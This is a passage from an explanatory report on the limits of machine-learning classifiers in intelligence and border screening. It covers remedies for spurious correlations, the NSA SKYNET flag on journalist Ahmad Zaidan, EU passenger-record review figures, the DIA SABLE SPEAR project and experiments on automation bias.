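2. Increase the weight of the example's group, by more if the loss is high.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

The method gives more weight to groups with high losses until the classifier improves on them. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and with the simpler remedy of training on equal numbers of examples from each group. They used three datasets: Waterbirds, the CelebA photographs (where gender is a shortcut for hair colour), and MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading clue that the sentences contradict each other.

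| | Average accuracy: ordinary | Average: equal groups | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: equal groups | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO greatly improved the worst group's results while slightly lowering the average. But it works only if the developers also stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly, for example by ending training early. A large network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land in its training data. Its loss on them is then close to zero, so the method can't identify the group as needing help, even though the network still misclassifies new waterbirds on land. With standard settings on CelebA, group DRO classified 41.1% of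 the worst group correctly, the same as ordinary training.

The harder problem for an agency is finding enough examples for each group. In the earlier example of 100 labelled couriers, the ten who did not regularly cross the border would form the smallest group. With seven couriers, as in SKYNET, that group might well be empty, and training cannot reduce the loss on a group with no examples.

The method is more practical for reducing false alarms, since innocent people are plentiful. An agency that suspected its classifier was wrongly flagging traders could collect a few thousand traders' phones, treat them as a group and train the classifier to do better on them. This helps only if some feature distinguishes traders from couriers. The accuracy in the table is far too low for screening. If traders own one in 20 of 55 million phones and the classifier wrongly flags 8.6% of the traders' phones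 (the error rate for the worst Waterbirds group), it will flag about 236,000 of them.

### What newer methods still need

Later research has tried to use fewer group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares eight existing methods. One of them, group DRO, needs a group label for every training example, while some others need none. Four of the eight need group labels only for the validation data, a separate set of examples that developers use to choose a model's settings. These four require much less labelling, but someone still has to know what the groups are.

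*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports the largest recent gains in this literature, using a method that also trains on unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used. The method beat ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, even though very little unlabelled data was available. Many of the rival methods barely helped, and some did worse than ordinary training. Several of the older ones try to make the training data and the new data look alike to the network, which can match the backgrounds instead of the birds.

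This is promising for intelligence agencies, which have far more unlabelled records than they can use. However, the method also learns from several labelled sources, and the result comes from tests with a single, obvious shortcut. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (late 2025) still relied on Waterbirds, CelebA and similar collections, and on networks designed in the 2010s. Success in such tests shows that a method can remove a shortcut the researchers already know about.

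*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier remedies and offers a broader test, with many different spurious correlations tried on general-purpose models that handle both pictures and text. The best model scored 37.9%. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that training on huge, varied datasets had not removed the problem by mid-2025.

### Looking for links that hold everywhere

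If an agency cannot name the shortcut, it may still be able to find features whose link with the label stays the same in different places. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019, called invariant risk minimization (IRM). The developer divides the training data into environments, such as regions or years. Training then looks for a way of representing the records, Φ, and a rule for scoring them, w, that meet this condition:

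minimise the total loss over all environments, provided that w is the best possible rule for Φ in every one of them

Suppose an agency has equal numbers of records from two regions, north and south, and half of the records belong to couriers. Each record has two features: a calling habit that a courier's job requires, and the phone company. The table shows how often each feature points to the correct label, assuming that the features' errors are independent.

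| | North | South | New region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling habit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Phone company | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The best weight for the calling habit, again the logarithm of its odds of being right, is ln(75/25) = 1.10 in both regions. The best weight for the phone company is ln(90/10) = 2.20 in the north and ln(80/20) = 1.39 in the south. Because no single weight is best in both regions, IRM should drop the company. Ordinary training combines the regions, where the company is right 85% of the time overall, and gives it a weight of 1.73. That is larger than the calling habit's weight, so the company determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree. In the new region, the ordinary classifier is right 10% of the time and the invariant one 75%.

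In a held-out test on the two original regions, however, the ordinary classifier would score 85% and the invariant one 75%, so an agency that chose by test score would pick the wrong one.

IRM has been much less successful in practice than in examples like this. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski's *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analysed a fairly general mathematical model and found that IRM failed to find the invariant rule more often than it succeeded. In the setting they studied, it offered no fundamental improvement over ordinary training. One reason is that with two regions and 80 features, some combination of spurious features will probably have the same link with the label in both regions by accident, and IRM cannot distinguish that combination from a genuine pattern.

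The exact condition is also hard to enforce, so developers use an approximation that checks only whether multiplying all the scores by a constant would reduce the loss in any environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that this approximation can miss simple invariant patterns and do worse than ordinary training in a new environment. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. Splitting seven couriers between two regions would leave three or four in each, too few to tell whether any link is the same in both.

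*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports small gains at best from IRM in tests on handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour is a misleading clue. With 500 training examples, IRM was 72% accurate on new data and ordinary training 69%, a gap not much bigger than the variation between repeated runs. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91% and ordinary training 90%. Training on grey versions of the same digits, which removed the colour clue, gave 82% with 500 examples and 93% with 2,000. When developers know what the shortcut is and can delete it cleanly, deleting it works better than using an algorithm to find it. But a clean deletion is seldom possible. In the images used by the pneumonia networks, for example, traces of the hospital were spread over most of the image.

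### Retraining the last layer

A neural network processes a record in layers. The early layers turn it into features, and the last layer weights these and adds them up to give the score. A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the genuine features and simply given them too little weight. In that case, developers can keep the early layers and replace only the last one:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
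2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Collect a smaller set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label, such as equal numbers of each type of bird on each background.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples.

In the earlier example, the genuine feature was right 90% of the time and the spurious one 95%, so training gave them weights of 2.20 and 2.94. Retraining on a balanced set, where the spurious feature is right only half the time, reduces its weight to ln(50/50) = 0. The genuine feature keeps its weight, and accuracy in use rises from 50% to 90%.

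Retraining only the last layer takes little compute because that layer is a small part of the network. But it fails if the network never learned the genuine feature or lost it before the last layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that features from earlier layers are often far more useful on unfamiliar data than those that reach the last layer. A classifier built on an earlier layer, without any data from the new setting, often did about as well as a last layer retrained with such data.

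An agency would also have to find balanced data for retraining. The data must include confirmed couriers who don't show the spurious pattern, and enough of them to keep the retrained last layer from learning new coincidences among its input features. In ResNet-50, that layer receives 2,048 features. SKYNET's random forest has no last layer, so its developers would have had to retrain the whole forest on balanced data.

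### Asking what drove a score

All these remedies would be easier to use if software could point out the shortcut. Explanation methods try to show why a classifier gave a particular score. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three types:

- feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the score;
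- concept activation, which measures how much the score depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes;
- training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced the score.

The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one case they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added the tag to other images and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% for every shortcut they tested.

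When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, feature attribution usually highlighted it. But this was unreliable evidence that a network used the tag, because the methods also tended to highlight it for networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed a shortcut based on a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

The more important test used images without the tag, as an engineer who had never thought of tags might. The flawed networks' explanations gave no clear sign of a problem. For most of the attribution methods, they looked rather different from a sound network's explanations, but an engineer with only the flawed network could not make that comparison.

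Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | No warning: sound model | No warning: flawed model | Warning: sound model | Warning: flawed model |
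|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model, but feature attribution and concept activation made them less confident in it. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation gave it a median rating below 3.

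*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Both papers used planted shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues worked only with images and doubted whether their findings would carry over to other kinds of data. A phone classifier with 80 named features may be easier to inspect. Most developers would be suspicious of a high weight on "phone company", but most would not be suspicious of a high weight on "trips per month", even if it mainly identified traders.

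### Events that have never happened

The tests described so far need at least a few real targets, and the JASON report considers the case where there are none. The US Department of Defense had asked JASON whether scientific models could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The group answered that it is "simply not possible to validate" a model that predicts rare events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

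Jim Harper, writing for the Cato Institute, took this as support for his view that data mining for terrorism is "a waste of time". But JASON's claim concerns only models that predict a specific event, and the Federation of American Scientists' *rare events* (2009) noted at the time that the report makes an exception for rare events that resemble more frequent ones.

The claim does not apply to routine smuggling or fraud, where new cases arrive all the time. If customs officers open 400 flagged containers, they can estimate their classifier's precision to within about five percentage points. Measuring the miss rate is possible too, but it takes more work and is expensive. If one container in 1,000 holds contraband, officers would have to open about 400,000 at random to find 400 that do.

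Rare attacks of a familiar kind are harder. JASON suggested breaking the problem into parts that happen often enough to test. An agency might use a model to identify terrorist cells without predicting what they will do, and could check the model against cells it already knows about. A search for couriers is such a problem, so JASON's argument doesn't rule it out. But JASON also warned against assuming that all terrorists belong in the same dataset. Data on the Irish Republican Army may be of little use for understanding al-Qaeda, and either group can change its methods once it learns how an agency is looking for it.

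Small attacks can also help to estimate the risk of large ones. JASON used a curve that Clauset and colleagues had fitted to terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2006, relating the number of deaths to how often attacks of that size occurred. From the published curve, JASON calculated a 23% chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York in 2001 during that period, and about a 7% chance of another somewhere in the world in the following ten years. These figures hold only if the largest attacks follow the same curve as smaller ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) notes that the data are sparsest and the estimates least stable for the largest attacks. Even a correct estimate would only help a government decide how much to spend on prevention and would not identify any suspects.

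A few correct predictions are weak evidence that a method works, because it may also have missed events and raised false alarms. JASON recalls that the Chinese government predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng in the 1970s. The government gave no warning of the 1976 Tangshan earthquake, which killed about a quarter of a million people, and in the late 1990s more than 30 widely publicised warnings were all wrong.

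For an attack with no precedent, such as a terrorist nuclear explosion, JASON's claim holds for the miss rate, since there are no past attacks for the model to catch or miss. An agency can still estimate the false alarm rate by running the model on ordinary months and counting the alarms. If the model raised none in 36 months, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one a year, which might be acceptable if an alarm led only to a closer look. JASON complained that the people working on these models had paid almost no attention to such figures.

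Work on the models nevertheless continued. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) summarises a classified workshop on models used by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction.

The nearest substitute for a real attack is an exercise in which a red team, a group playing the enemy, plans an attack and leaves traces for the agency to find. JASON criticised a planned month-long exercise with at least three attacks under way, because the players would know there was something to find. It wanted exercises that usually contained no threat and that let the red team change its plans to avoid detection. Such exercises would measure how often the agency missed the attacks the red team had thought of.

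## What analysts add to flagged material

Testing can estimate how many of a classifier's flags are wrong, but not which ones. Working that out is the analysts' job. Procedures vary between agencies, but a careful examination of a flag has five steps:

1. Confirm whose record it is and that the data are correct.
2. Find out what triggered the flag.
3. List the explanations, innocent and hostile, that could produce the same record.
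4. Look for evidence outside the screened data that would tell those explanations apart.
5. Decide which explanation is most likely, state how confident the judgement is, and report or discard the flag.

The best-known public example is a flag from the NSA's SKYNET programme. The Intercept (2015) published a slide from June 2012 about Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slide shows his photograph, name and terrorist watch list number, labels him a "member of Al-Qa'ida" and of the Muslim Brotherhood, and adds that he "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. The NSA declined to answer questions about him, so it is not publicly known whether or how its analysts examined the flag.

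### Whose phone it was

SKYNET scored phones, so an analyst first had to connect a flagged phone to a person. The slide labels the highest-scoring selector that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB" Zaidan, where "PROB" is apparently short for "probably". A news bureau may own several phones, and a driver or producer may carry one registered to the boss, so someone other than Zaidan may have made the suspicious trips.

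An analyst could compare the phone's location with places where Zaidan had certainly been, such as the sites of live broadcasts. Ten matches out of ten would be strong evidence that the phone was his, unless a colleague always travelled with him.

The data can also be wrong. If a phone company recorded the wrong coordinates for a mast, a phone that never left home could seem to travel every day. If the company gave an old number to a new customer, the records could show two people's movements as one person's. Analysts need little knowledge of terrorism to check for such mistakes, but when a mistake explains a flag, they don't need to look for another cause.

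### What triggered the flag

The analyst next needs to know which features raised the score, because an innocent explanation has to account for them. The Intercept describes a second SKYNET presentation that lists some of the behaviour the programme looked for. The programme searched for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and for the people they called on arrival. Other signs were frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only received calls, visits to airports and overnight trips.

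Reporting trips could easily explain the travel and the overnight stays, but would less easily explain a phone that only ever received calls. A random forest doesn't give a reason for its score, but an analyst can get a rough idea of what raised it by editing the record and rescoring it, as in a stress test.

The analyst also has to separate the score from any label already in the files. The catalogue entry for *SKYNET* in an online archive of Snowden's documents says that the presentation labels Zaidan a member of a terrorist group because of his travel. The Intercept thinks the label came first. His watch-list number came from a database of more than a million names that American intelligence agencies share, which suggests the government already had a file on him.

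The Intercept's reading is more plausible. The classifier could not have inferred from phone records that someone belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, so somebody must have taken that from other records. The presentation gives no evidence for the label. If the label was wrong, people may have made the mistake, so the case does not show machine error alone.

The NSA team used Zaidan as an example of what SKYNET could do. If his label was wrong, the team treated an earlier human mistake as evidence that the classifier worked.

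### Explanations that fit the same record

Zaidan covered the Taliban and al-Qaeda, so he had to contact militants and travel to meet them. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected to treating a reporter's normal contact with sources as evidence of terrorism. But a courier would show the same pattern of contact and travel, and so might several other kinds of people.

| Explanation for the travel and contacts | What else an analyst would expect to find |
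|---|---|
| The owner is a courier | Messages or money passing secretly between militants |
| The owner is a reporter | Interviews or reports published soon after the trips |
| The owner is a reporter who also works as a courier | Both of the above |
| A driver or colleague carries the phone | Trips on days when the owner was somewhere else |
| The owner works for Pakistani intelligence | Regular contact with government offices |

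The last explanation is realistic. According to The Intercept, SKYNET's other top hits included members of Pakistan's main spy agency and people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. One entry's only description was "Sikh Extremist".

Zaidan's work as a journalist sometimes looked very much like a courier's. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another tape at his office gate. He received the tapes as a journalist, and Al Jazeera broadcast them. In phone records, though, the first meeting might have looked like one courier passing a message to another.

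In a later interview, published by The Intercept as *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for sides that do not talk to each other. He also asked why meeting bin Laden should bring suspicion on a non-Westerner but not on Western reporters such as Peter Bergen. Bergen, who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called Zaidan a first-class journalist and said by the same standard any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect.

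Zaidan's complaint suggests a useful check. An analyst could imagine the same travel and contacts under Bergen's name and ask whether "member of al-Qaeda" still seemed the best explanation. If it did not, the analyst would need to say what other evidence justified the different conclusion about Zaidan.

### Evidence from outside the phone records

Travel barely helped distinguish couriers from traders, and the same problem arises with reporters. Suppose an analyst has decided that a phone's owner is either a courier or a reporter and considers the two equally likely. The figures in this table are invented.

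| Evidence | Chance if courier | Chance if reporter | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular trips between two cities | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Calls to known militants | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Broadcast interviews with the people he visited | 2% | 80% | 0.025 |

If the pieces of evidence are independent, the trips and calls together raise the probability that he is a courier from 50% to only 54%. The broadcasts then reduce it to about 3%. An hour of watching television might therefore settle the matter when more months of phone records would add little. However, the broadcasts do not rule out a reporter who also works as a courier. To rule that out, the analyst would need evidence about what he carried, perhaps from an informant or an intercepted message.

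There was plenty of outside evidence about Zaidan. He told The Intercept that he had published every interview and lived openly in Islamabad, where American officials could have asked him about his work. Another source was al-Qaeda's own papers, which US forces had taken from bin Laden's house in May 2011, 13 months before the date on the slide.

In August 2010, bin Laden wrote to his deputies about a documentary Zaidan was planning. He told them to get "brother Ahmad Zaydan's" questions and to suggest a broadcast on the tenth anniversary of the 11 September attacks, but otherwise to stay out of the details. In another letter he warned that someone might be monitoring Zaidan without his knowledge, or might hide a tracking chip in his belongings before a meeting. The Intercept concluded that al-Qaeda saw Zaidan as a journalist it felt comfortable dealing with. Sandee (2015), in *Declassified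 and released al-Qa'ida document mentions Al-Jazeera's Ahmed Zaidan*, drew attention to Zaidan's appearance in al-Qaeda's papers but acknowledged that nobody knew whether he was a member.

The letters are more consistent with al-Qaeda hoping to use the reporter than with his being a member, because bin Laden would hardly have needed to influence one of his own men indirectly. They do not prove that he was not a member, and it is unclear whether anyone on the SKYNET team had read them.

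An analyst also has to check whether apparently separate sources are independent. Zaidan, who is Syrian, reported from a rebel stronghold in Syria in early 2012. He said Syrian state television claimed soon afterwards that al-Qaeda's leader had sent him there. An analyst would have reason to doubt that this claim independently confirmed the American watch-list entry. The Syrian government had an obvious motive to discredit Zaidan, and one government might have been repeating the other, although no public evidence links the two claims.

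### Judging and reporting

American analysts follow written standards for this last step. Dudley (2021), in *Lessons from SABLE SPEAR*, names two directives, one on analytic standards and one on citing sources. The rules and related training cover how to overcome cognitive biases, avoid political influence and communicate how confident analysts are in their judgments.

An analyst's estimate of how likely something is differs from the analyst's confidence in that estimate. An analyst might think a phone is unlikely to belong to a courier but have little confidence in the estimate because it depends on one informant. A report should give both, so that readers know how easily new evidence could change the conclusion.

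The Zaidan slide contains a caveat about who owned the phone but none about his membership of al-Qaeda. A slide is not a finished intelligence report, and the file behind the watch-list entry may have contained sources and caveats. But anyone who saw only the slide would not have known how good the evidence was. An analyst with only the phone records could have justified this note, for example: "An Al Jazeera journalist probably used this phone. His travel and contacts are consistent with his work. There is no evidence that he is a courier."

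If the analyst discards the flag, it helps to record why. Otherwise the same journalist may come up again next month, and another analyst will have to start over. Mistakes can also endanger the person flagged. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," Zaidan told The Intercept.

### The argument that people must supply meaning

People might be necessary for this work simply because they catch errors. A more ambitious argument is that software cannot do it at all, because the work requires an understanding of what behaviour means:

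1. A score measures how closely a record resembles earlier records.
2. The agency wants to know what a person intends.
3. The same record can fit several different intentions.
4. Therefore the score cannot tell the agency what the person intends.
5. Therefore a human being has to work it out.

Dudley makes a similar argument using the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who describes causal reasoning as a ladder with three rungs. The first is association, or what one observation suggests about another. The second is intervention, or what would happen if someone acted. The third is counterfactual reasoning, or what would have happened if the facts had been different. Pearl wrote that machine-learning programs work almost entirely on the first rung.

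After a classifier associates a pattern of travel with couriers, an analyst can ask whether Zaidan would have made the same trips if he had not been a reporter. If not, his job explains the travel, which then gives little reason to suspect anything else. Dudley concludes that analysts will remain essential for this kind of counterfactual reasoning.

The first four steps are fairly convincing for a system like SKYNET. The Zaidan case supports the third step, since his phone records were consistent with being either a courier or a reporter. The first step is weaker for software that analyzes written messages, because people may state their intentions outright in them.

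The fifth step is the weakest because it does not follow from the fourth. If a phone record fits several explanations, an analyst with only that record can't choose between them either. In the invented example, the broadcasts made it possible to choose, and in principle software could find and weigh them too. The fifth step therefore depends on a further claim that only people can think of the possible explanations or judge the evidence for them. Pearl's view of machine learning supports that claim for the programs he had in mind, but it may not hold for language models.

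People also misinterpret evidence, as the label on Zaidan may show. A better reason to keep a person in charge of the final judgement is that others can ask that person to explain it and hold them responsible if it was careless. This reason would still apply if software became better than people at interpreting evidence.

### What happens to matches on airline passengers

Nobody has published how often NSA or GCHQ analysts discard a flag. The best public measurement comes from Europe, where airlines send passenger name records (PNR) to a Passenger Information Unit in each participating country under a 2016 directive. These booking details may include the itinerary, contact information, payment method and baggage. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reviews how the system has worked.

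Before a flight, software compares each booking with police databases, watch lists and "pre-determined criteria". These criteria are rules for finding people the police do not already know about, such as passengers who paid cash at the last minute for a route that drug traffickers often use. The directive requires staff to check every match individually "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police or another authority. All the member states covered by the review had put this duty into national law.

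The Commission published the share of passengers whose records matched and the share who remained after review. The table converts these percentages to numbers per million passengers.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dropped | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of matches dropped | 84% | 81% |

Reviewers therefore dropped more than four out of five matches in both years. Some of the dropped matches may have been correct but for offences outside the directive, which covers only terrorism and serious crime, so the share of matches that were wrong may have been lower.

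Many of the mistakes probably concerned identity. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who shares a name with someone on a watch list. Passengers supply the booking information themselves and nobody verifies it, but reviewers can compare it with other details, such as passport data that some airlines collect at check-in. Some countries were still at an early stage of using pre-determined criteria, and the figures do not separate matches based on criteria from those based on lists of names. The figures are therefore better evidence that reviewers can correct mistaken identities than that they can interpret suspicious behaviour.

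Reviewers reduced the number of matches in 2019 by a factor of about 5.4. Even if they kept every real target, precision (the share of matches that are real targets) could have risen by no more than that factor. Using the earlier assumption of 100 couriers, an equally selective review of SKYNET's flags would have raised precision from 1.1% to about 6% at best. When targets are that rare, analysts would have to discard far more than four flags out of five to be left with mostly real couriers.

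Nobody knows how many of the 1,100 passengers per million were involved in terrorism or serious crime. The police and other authorities often gave the Passenger Information Units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and long investigations. The published figures do not show how many real targets the reviewers dropped by mistake. The Commission acknowledged that national statistics were "not fully standardised" and unsuitable for hard quantitative analysis.

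The Commission nevertheless concluded that the system delivered targeted results, because only a small fraction of passengers were referred to the authorities. This argument is weak because a system could refer very few people and still choose the wrong ones. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, questioned the conclusion and noted that the Commission had offered few case studies for such a large amount of processing. EDRi (2020), a network of digital rights groups, complained that the Commission seemed to rely entirely on information from the member states and had not asked people who had filed complaints.

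The case studies show how passenger records can add evidence to an investigation that began without them. In one, the police had been looking for a man for more than ten years and had a phone number they believed was his. They worked out when and where the phone had been abroad and searched for passengers who had flown to and from those places on the same days. Only one otherwise unknown person matched. His booking revealed a new identity, an email address and a home address, and the police arrested him.

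In another case, police caught two men exchanging drugs and money, and the men denied knowing each other. Passenger records showed that they had travelled together 20 times in two years, sitting side by side. Member states chose these examples, so they do not show how often the records help. In both cases, investigators used the records to answer a specific question, which is easier than searching all passengers for suspicious behaviour.

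### The EU court's limits on self-learning systems

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a different court from the one that decided *Big Brother Watch*, upheld the passenger directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), countries may not collect passenger records for flights within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

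According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), the court relied on manual review as a safeguard and noted that five out of six people matched had been falsely identified. That proportion is about right for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019. "Falsely identified" may also be too strong if some of the discarded matches were correct but outside the directive's scope.

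The court also held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change the assessment process "without human intervention or review". One reason, according to an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, was that people need to understand a decision to decide whether to challenge it in court. The court considered this especially important where software might discriminate.

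A fixed rule can be challenged in court. If a unit stops passengers who pay cash at the last minute, a judge can ask whether that behaviour is linked to trafficking and whether the rule unfairly affects a particular group. If a system reweighted cash payments every night, the rule that flagged a passenger in March might no longer exist by a hearing in June. The reviewer would also find it hard to judge whether a match makes sense without knowing what caused it.

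Another Verfassungsblog (2023) article calls the ruling's wording ambiguous and suggests that the court might allow machine learning to help set the criteria under very strict conditions. For example, software could analyze the bookings of convicted smugglers and propose a rule, which an officer would then check and make final.

A classifier like SKYNET's random forest, trained once and then left unchanged, would not be modifying itself, so the court's ban on self-learning systems might not strictly apply. But a passenger might still be unable to find out why it had flagged them, and the court's concern about informed challenges would count against it. The ruling concerns passenger records and does not govern how signals intelligence agencies search phone data.

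### SABLE SPEAR

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had more success with SABLE SPEAR, a project that looked for people and companies trafficking the synthetic opioid fentanyl. Craig Dudley, a division chief at the agency, described it in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2021). In 2019 the agency hired a small Silicon Valley company to map the trade using publicly available data, mostly from the internet. *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis* (Van Dam, 2019), an article from the agency's own news service, describes the project's purpose as collecting information on foreign sources and people associated with the synthetic opioid market.

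Analysts were involved from the start. They explained the problem to the company, suggested which datasets might be useful and described some typical patterns in the trade. Two data scientists from another agency helped the analysts and the company understand each other. The DIA also told the company to "show its work" by citing evidence for each finding to the standard expected in an intelligence report.

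After four months, the company presented its first results. Compared with the analysts' own work, it had identified:

- 100% more companies involved in illegal activity, or twice as many;
- 400% more people, or five times as many;
- 900% more illegal activities, or ten times as many.

The analysts then checked the evidence and judged some findings to be false positives. The company used their feedback to correct the part of the software that had caused the mistakes. This process is much like the first four steps in examining a flag, and it was practical because the analysts could see why the software had made each connection.

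Dudley does not report how many false positives the analysts found, or whether the increases include them. Suppose the analysts had identified 100 people, all correctly, and the software identified 500. If 300 of the 500 were wrong, the software would still have found twice as many real traffickers as the analysts, but with a precision of only 40%. It is also unclear whether the software found everyone the analysts had found.

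Dudley was describing a project he had helped run, and no independent test of it is public. The project's results were also compared with the analysts' existing work, which does not show what they could have achieved with the same data and four months to search it. If most of the leads survived checking, the project is still good evidence that software can find leads analysts miss.

The task was much easier than looking for couriers in phone records, because an online advertisement for fentanyl openly offers something illegal, while people travel from Peshawar to Lahore for all sorts of reasons. The base rate was probably much higher too, since the software could concentrate on places where people sold drugs. Analysts still had to interpret the advertisements, because a swindler who took customers' money and sent nothing would post the same ones as a real dealer, and so might an undercover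 police officer.

In the second phase, the project gave each person or company a score on a "criminality index". Someone who posted 30 advertisements scored higher than someone who posted four, and selling several kinds of illegal goods raised the score further. The index measured visible activity, so a major supplier who never advertised online could score lower than a busy street dealer. Dudley wrote that the scores allowed the agencies to prioritise people "not for extensive investigation, but for validation and arrest". Validation would therefore have to distinguish dealers from swindlers and undercover officers, which the index could not do.

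Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor, Rhombus Power, had also used generative AI to summarize the evidence for possible criminal cases, saving many hours of work. American officials shared the project's results with the Chinese authorities and urged them to crack down on the trade.

The remaining limit was the number of people available to act on the results. In August 2019, Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* reported that the team was "overwhelming law enforcement with solid tips".

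## When human review fails to correct the machine

Human review improves on a classifier only when analysts disagree with it and are right. The European passenger figures show that reviewers can reject most of what software flags, but they don't show how often those rejections were correct. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know the correct answer in every case.

### Following wrong advice

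Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose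 at random whether the advice was right.

The table shows the estimated chance that people changed their answer after AI advice, depending on their background in AI.

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI tools) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
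| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it. But changing an answer after getting advice was not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

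Better evidence comes from the people who did badly in practice. Among those with the least background in AI, about 50% of changes corrected a wrong answer, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. The result at the top of the knowledge scale is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

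| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

These percentages are shares of all rounds, including those when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

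The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably misleading. The advice was correct in about half of the cadets' rounds, or roughly 258, so 229 rejections would mean that they rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice. Yet they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so they should usually have agreed with correct advice. The count therefore probably includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice.

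The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets may differ from other students in unmeasured ways.

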